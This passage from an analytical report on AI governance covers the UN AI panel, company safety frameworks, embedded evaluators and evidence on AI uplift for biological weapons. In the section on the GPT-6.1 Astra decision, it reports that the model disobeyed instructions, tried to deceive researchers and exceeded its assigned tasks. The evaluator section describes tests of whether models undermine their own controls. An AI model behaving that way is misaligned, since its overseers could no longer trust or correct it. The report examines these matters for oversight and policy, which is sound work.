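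Other scientific bodies have stricter rules. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations. They want the UN Panel to adopt the most open of these approaches and to have a committee that can require members to withdraw from particular topics. They also propose pooling donations, so that no government's money supports a particular report, and separating the scientific work from the secretariat, which is coordinated by a UN office with its own policy role.

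The Panel has partly achieved that separation. The staff who help with drafting and editing answer to the Panel on substance and to the United Nations University, a research institution, on administrative matters. But the preliminary report also credits rapporteurs from several UN agencies, which have their own programmes and budgets to defend.

Avoiding every connection is hard, even for the critics. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote both articles, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Tech Policy Press, which published them, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The July article discloses both facts, so readers can take them into account.

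### Expertise and distance from industry

Oweke counts four Panel members, a tenth of the total, whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. One is Joëlle Barral, whom Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identified as a senior director at Google DeepMind. During the negotiations, governments had widely agreed that the Panel should be protected from such companies' influence.

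The Panel would lose knowledge if it excluded industry. The private sector produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Panel, and few academics have trained a frontier model. Someone who has trained one can tell whether a proposed test is practical or whether a published result would surprise people inside the companies. Academics are not entirely independent either, since industry funds much AI research.

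Appointing company employees to the Panel only partly solves the problem of access to company data. Employees who serve in a personal capacity still owe confidentiality to their employers and cannot hand over unpublished test results. The Panel gains their judgement, along with any bias in it, but it would need agreements with their companies to get the data.

Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the others, but expertise may matter more than votes. If only six members understood how companies train the newest models, and four of those six worked for technology companies, the rest might defer to them on the questions where their employers had the most at stake. The Safety Report reduces this danger by consulting developers as reviewers but keeping their employees off the writing team. The UN Panel could achieve something similar by asking such members to comment on, but not draft, chapters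 about their employers.

Panel members can also have non-commercial interests. The list of UN Panel members identifies Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. A scientist who has spent years studying catastrophic risk may sincerely judge it more important than colleagues do, and the critics observe that the preliminary report's priorities resemble the research agendas of the Panel's most prominent members. Removing everyone with a stake or a strong opinion would leave few experts, so the Panel needs a way to show disagreement. It reports a "broad consensus" and adds that it expects no member to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points members disputed.

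### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

People who call for an "IPCC for AI" disagree about how much of the IPCC to copy. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. This makes it hard for them to disown the findings later, but the process takes years and lets them bargain over the wording.

According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN negotiations on AI, the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree, the negotiators adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel to write its own rules on evidence, drafting and conflicts of interest. In the IPCC, member governments decide such rules together.

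Oweke warns that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce findings that governments consider irrelevant. Although he took one side in the negotiations, the fate of the Global Biodiversity Assessment supports his warning. But IPCC-style approval requires consensus, which would have slowed the Panel's reports and given the governments that voted against the Panel a chance to weaken them.

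One way around this dilemma is to divide the work. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recommended in 2024 that a broad UN process build political legitimacy while a faster, expert-led one assessed the risks of advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed combining legitimacy with fast, expert-led assessment in one institution. Working groups of experts would report twice a year, and more often on urgent topics, and could publish preliminary drafts on their own authority. A committee of experts would write the annual report. A separate advisory council could then review and annotate it, recording objections without giving the objectors a veto.

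The 2025 proposal for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, bypasses governments. The Safety Report already reviews evidence, but the proposal argues that no institution establishes what researchers as a group believe to inform AI policy. A conference could survey or convene thousands of specialists. But many of them work for AI companies, and a government with few researchers at NeurIPS would have little reason to regard the result as its own.

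| Body or proposal | Who writes | Who else can affect the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists from many countries | Governments review drafts and approve summaries | Every five to seven years |
| Safety Report | Bengio and an independent writing team | Nominated experts, companies and civil society comment | About once a year, with shorter updates |
| UN Panel | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | UN staff support drafting, but the UN cannot veto findings | Once a year, with thematic briefs |
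| Oxford Martin proposal | A committee and working groups of experts | An advisory council may review and annotate the annual report | Once a year, with reports from working groups every six months |

The current arrangement is roughly what Pouget and colleagues recommended, with the UN Panel as the broad body and the Safety Report as the specialised one. The division is less clear in practice, because the UN Panel has worked quickly and devoted its first brief to advanced AI, the Safety Report's subject. Bengio's role in both does make it easier for them to coordinate.

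## Company safety frameworks and outside evaluators

The UN Panel's complaint that developers define their own risk thresholds is about their safety frameworks. The current versions of the three oldest frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies use some outside research, but their own managers make most of the judgements that a release depends on.

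### From a list of dangers to a release decision

Anthropic lists four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that speeds up research enough to upset international security. OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. The framework therefore gives less attention to dangers that nobody can yet measure, although public research might help most with those.

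Anthropic's list, unlike OpenAI's, has no separate entry for cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI has given a model its highest rating. Anthropic can deal with cyberattacks under its other policies, but a reader who compared only the thresholds would get two different ideas of what frontier models might do.

Staff then test the model. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks and soon went out of date. It began to require an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model was far enough below each threshold. This approach is easier to adapt to change but harder for outsiders to check. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy's web page that ruling out that a model had reached one threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

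Outside scientists take part at this stage mainly as invited testers. OpenAI has given outside organisations early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these organisations tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to its frontier safety web page, which leaves the choice to the company.

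Companies use capability thresholds to make decisions from test results, and Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard these are to write. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Progress compounds, so doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

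In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady pace does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. For example, if progress would have dropped to threefold a year but AI kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, according to the amended share prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day before the announcement, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, but outsiders can't test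 models the company hasn't built yet.

The companies borrow more from outside for their safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to security levels devised by RAND, a US research organisation, which rank protections against theft according to the attackers they should withstand. For misuse risks, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* starts from RAND's Level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded groups. Anthropic thinks developers of the most dangerous models will probably need Level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading states' hackers. Companies rely largely on their own staff to judge whether safeguards also stop ordinary users from misusing a model. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined.

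At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. None of the three policies gives a regulator or an independent scientist a vote.

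### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

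| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores suggest that many companies could improve their governance quickly, since appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no new science. Better analysis may have to wait for better methods, because even the industry's best practices combined scored only 39 percent.

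Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified dangers. For loss of control, many described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often reserved the right to decide later on major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

The scores measure written commitments, and a careful company can have a vague document. Scoring also involved judgement, and some of the people who wrote the standard also applied it. Anthropic's score predates its rewrite of February 2026, so it doesn't describe the current policy. But outsiders often have little besides the framework to help them predict what a company will do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

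All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues, who had found the same gap, warn that without a stated limit like the one in aviation, risk can keep rising while safeguards fall behind. They want each developer to publish its own tolerance until regulators set one, consult the public about it, and justify any major departure from the norms of other industries.

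Setting a numerical risk limit would be easier than showing that a model meets it, because AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the data aviation regulators have from millions of flights. Campos and colleagues suggest breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts to estimate each one, such as how much a model raises the odds that criminals install malicious software at a large company. These estimates would be rough, but outsiders could see and dispute them.

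Anthropic's current policy still contains no numerical risk tolerance. For some thresholds, it recommends "a strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, without defining either phrase. The company also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is more transparent than setting a tolerance without disclosing it, but the company still makes the judgement itself.

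### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating meant that with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing the model.

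On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

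Outsiders could learn from this that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a major product, and roughly what kind of behaviour had worried the company. The decision is better evidence than a written promise because OpenAI gave up a launch.

General descriptions of bad behaviour do not show whether OpenAI set the right standard. To judge that, an outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's test results, the pass mark and the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks before. The published framework is little help because GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its behaviour, while the framework's thresholds are for capabilities and none covers honesty. An outsider would also want to know whether OpenAI's staff could still use the model internally, where a deceptive model can do harm without being released.

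OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to issue 195 of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI. Without comparable results for both models, outsiders can't tell how much the new model's behavior improved and how much the company changed its tests or standards.

When a newer model is more deceptive than its predecessor, scientists would also like to know why. If a training method caused the change, other developers may be using it too. Medical researchers had a similar problem with drug trials that companies abandoned and never published, and partly solved it by having companies register trials before starting them. AI has no equivalent register of models that failed.

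On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success. The documents would record the reasoning behind a decision like the cancellation while the model was still in training. OpenAI describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

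### The problem of acting alone

A company that holds back a model loses sales, while everyone shares any gain in safety. There may be no gain if its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals. If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, the annual chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 percent. If one developer stops and the others carry on unchanged, it falls to 3.9 percent. But if the other four rush to win its customers and their risk rises to 1.3 percent each, the total rises to 5.1 percent, which is higher than if no one had paused.

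Anthropic used an argument of this kind to justify rewriting its policy. In the original version, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic now writes that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. How strong this argument is depends on how rivals would respond. In the example above, their risk would have to rise by about a quarter before a pause backfired. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, and the argument is convenient for any company that would prefer to continue.

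Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For its own part, Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse, keeping logs of all critical AI development, and publishing risk reports every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

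The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, once AI can automate research, a developer should show that even hackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also limit its chief executive's ability to get round the rules on using the models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It thinks third parties with authority over all the relevant developers should judge whether each company's safety arguments are good enough, ideally under harmonised national laws. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily until then.

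Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong case for safety. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The policy contains no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, when a delay would hurt the company most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

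OpenAI's framework explicitly allows the company to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). To do so, OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, if the rival's safeguards are weak, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still meet the last condition.

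Companies have sometimes paused development or release without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company that pauses general release may still train stronger models or use them internally.

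Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This may work for measures that are cheap to copy and attractive to staff. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales, and Amodei himself wants legislation that would include limits on the pace of development.

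Many employees want governments to get involved too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter cannot show how many of their colleagues disagree. OpenAI has since proposed that developers share a set of thresholds and show that adequate safeguards are in place before they pass each one. It did not specify the exact level of the first threshold.

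Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on such limits among themselves. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually lead to higher prices or worse products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

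In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, which collects antitrust experts' views on a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most respondents opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share test methods and accident reports, and courts could still step in if the companies discussed prices. Guidance would help less with an agreement to delay new models, because that directly limits what customers can buy. A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

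### Evaluators inside the companies

Whether developers slow down by law or by agreement, each will want proof that the others are complying. Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators have to be inside the company to examine these.

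Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. The company compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, although those examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

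OpenAI followed a month later with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look at training, testing and internal use, and at whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, including what it was unable to examine. Transluce's staff are spending six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to *Announcing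 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. An evaluator with a fixed scope can answer the agreed questions, but may have to stop when the evidence leads to another part of the company. The pilots are also shorter than GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends. It calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

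METR had already tried another way to make private evidence public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all. The public report helps with adding up risks, because readers can look for weaknesses that several companies share. However, the companies had to approve any private information METR disclosed, so they could withhold the most embarrassing facts.

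Redactions are less harmful when readers know where they are and whether they matter. Anthropic's policy is to disclose that a redaction exists and usually to give a brief reason. When it commissions an external review of a risk report, the reviewers see a nearly complete version and state publicly whether the missing material affects any disagreement they have with the company. A scientist on an international panel could use that statement without seeing that material.

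The policy requires such a review only if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research and also omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can, however, request one at any time. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to respond, so their comments may come after the company has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the report's misalignment assessment, but Claude's review cannot replace an independent opinion.

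Evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because a company can decline to invite them back. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, but organisations that specialise in testing frontier models may struggle to meet that standard. Few organisations have the necessary skills. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the UN Panel used METR's investigation for the brief on the Hugging Face incident. If METR makes a mistake, several apparently separate sources may therefore repeat it.

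Scientific panels lack evidence gathered inside AI companies by people who don't sell the product, and embedded evaluators could provide it. This evidence will be most useful if the evaluators test specific statements, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. For example, OpenAI said in November that it monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Evaluators with access to the company's systems could look for exceptions and publish how many they found and how they searched. The Safety Report could then cite the result, and evaluators at other companies could run the same check.

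## Biological misuse: one risk followed through both systems

Anthropic, OpenAI, the Safety Report and the UN Panel all list biological weapons among the dangers of AI. One shared concern is that a chatbot could help people without scientific training make such weapons. Researchers have tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory, which is more than they have done for most AI risks, but nobody can say with confidence how large the risk is.

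Much of the argument is about uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. But uplift is only one factor in the risk, and no single institution is well placed to estimate all the factors.

### Who can estimate what

| Factor | Who could estimate it best | Who does so now |
|---|---|---|
| N: people who would try in a year | Governments, from intelligence and police work | Governments, mostly in secret; companies see some attempts by their own users |
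| p: chance that each succeeds without AI | Academic trials with a group that has no AI | One large trial, for laboratory work by novices |
| u: uplift, as a multiple of p | Academic trials, using models that companies supply | Companies, mostly in small trials, and a few outside groups |
| f: chance that safeguards fail and the person gets the help | The company, with outside testers checking its work | Mostly the company |
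| H: harm if an attack succeeds | Governments and public health researchers | The same people, for outbreaks in general |

Multiplied together, the factors give the expected harm in a year:

N × p × [1 + f × (u − 1)] × H

The part in square brackets is the effect of AI. It equals 1 if the safeguards never fail and u if they always do.

Suppose 100 people would attempt a biological attack each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 percent a year. A model without safeguards that multiplies each person's chances by 1.4 raises this to 1.4 percent. A far more capable model that multiplies them by five also produces a risk of 1.4 percent if its safeguards fail one time in ten. But if those safeguards actually fail half the time, the risk is 3 percent. An error in estimating how often safeguards fail therefore matters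 more as models become more capable.

The formula is a simplification. AI might increase the number of people who try, for instance by making an attack look easier. Most current risk models treat their factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

Uplift also varies by type of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, argues that people acting alone mainly gain information and are still held back by a lack of practical skill, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. Insiders may be able to get around checks that would stop anyone else. States gain relatively less because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. An analyst should therefore estimate the risk separately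 for each group.

A company knows far more about its own safeguards than about how many people want to commit an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for research that could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Only Anthropic could have supplied this evidence but, as with the companies' reports on cyberattacks, the published cases are a poor guide to the total number of attempts. The users were trained scientists, whereas the largest public trial of uplift tested novices.

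### Acting before the evidence was in

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models with stronger safeguards. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. The companies reported tightening their security, restricting how people could use the models and monitoring use in real time.

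"Could not rule out" is a much weaker statement than "found". For years, companies had relied on written biology tests for reassurance, because a model that knew less than an expert probably couldn't help a novice very much. By early 2025, models scored too well for the tests to provide that reassurance. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a co-author of the later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026). A high score removes one reason to think that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to do anything dangerous.

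Trials with human participants had not settled the question either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials. In 2024, a study of 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts both found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with eight people, but a trial that small could detect only a very large effect. A controlled trial of two newer Anthropic models then measured uplift of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.

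On this evidence, adding safeguards was a reasonable precaution, although filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate scientists. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show it needs them will have to delay its model or release it without them. The METR article recommends building them early for this reason, and adds that early use gives developers time to reduce the number of harmless questions a model refuses.

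Outsiders know little about how often these safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7 percent chance. A company could then truthfully say that it stops about 93 percent of attempts, even though a skilled attacker who tries ten times has about an even chance of getting through. The tests covered general defences, and the biological safeguards may be stronger.

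For open-weight models, f may be close to 1, since anyone who downloads a model can modify it. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model refuses or steers away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests on average, but that figure may not hold for a retrained copy. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but researchers restored it by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better, though developers can't easily be sure they have found all of it.

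### A randomised trial with novices

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured uplift as if that safeguard had failed.

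The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main question in advance, so they could not switch to a more striking one after seeing the data.

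Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

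Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group reached 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful.

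The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The setting was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would have stopped some of them. But they had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might take longer and learn to use the models better.

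AI companies helped pay for the trial through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The team registered its plans in advance, and other researchers have since re-examined the records. Both steps matter because a finding of little uplift suits AI companies.

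Despite its limits, the trial corrected expert opinion. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. The METR article reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. Without the trial, they would have had to rely on tests of written answers, which produced very different results. In one such 2026 study, 57 novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it, according to the same comparison of published trials. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so most of the gap probably reflects the difference between answering a question and doing the work.

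### Newer models

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that began with a choice people could make at a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group went into their final attempt with an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41 percent. The original data had suggested that 56 people chose correctly, which put the success rate at 21 percent and made it seem that a lack of practical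 skill had stopped the rest.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the trial's result, and better models could remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is uncertain because some of the people who received bad advice might have failed anyway.

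SecureBio scientists also dispute how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, p is higher than many officials assume. The trial offers some evidence against this, because 71 of the 76 people with only the internet failed to complete the core tasks in a laboratory equipped for them. It does not show how many would have succeeded with a year to practise, or by an easier route.

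A large increase in uplift would raise the overall danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. In the formula above, a fivefold uplift doubles the risk if safeguards fail a quarter of the time. The forecasters may have had other reasons for their estimate, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, but the new consensus could still be wrong.

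The METR article proposes holding such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests companies run before each release. Companies could pool the funding, or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost less than $4 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions it costs to develop a leading model. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Whether AI helps teams of experts would be even harder to study.

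This schedule works only if a company can correct its mistakes. If a trial finds that a model on the company's own servers is too helpful, the company can strengthen the safeguards within weeks. It cannot recall an open-weight model, so it needs the evidence before releasing one.

### Why the UN Panel still sees an evidence gap

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed biological and chemical misuse among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using engineered biological agents. But it says the extent of the risk is poorly understood, as are the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

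The first of these statements is slightly stronger than the laboratory evidence supports, because the largest trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who finished. The statement better fits the studies of written answers and planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. For example, averaging the fourfold gain in written accuracy with the trial's 1.4-fold estimate would produce a number with no clear meaning.

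Better trials would narrow the gap but not close it. They can improve the estimates of p and u, but they can't measure how many people would attempt an attack. Governments may have information on that, but they have good reasons not to give it to an international panel that publishes its findings. Companies hold most of the evidence on f. The Panel is also not allowed to assess the military side of the problem, so it can say little about states. According to the review, even modest help to states could be significant.

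The Safety Report similarly concludes that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI increases the overall risk, partly because would-be attackers face material barriers and partly because uplift is hard to study (Bengio et al., 2026). It also notes that some of the same abilities are useful in medical research, so a government that restricts them on weak evidence could slow the development of treatments.

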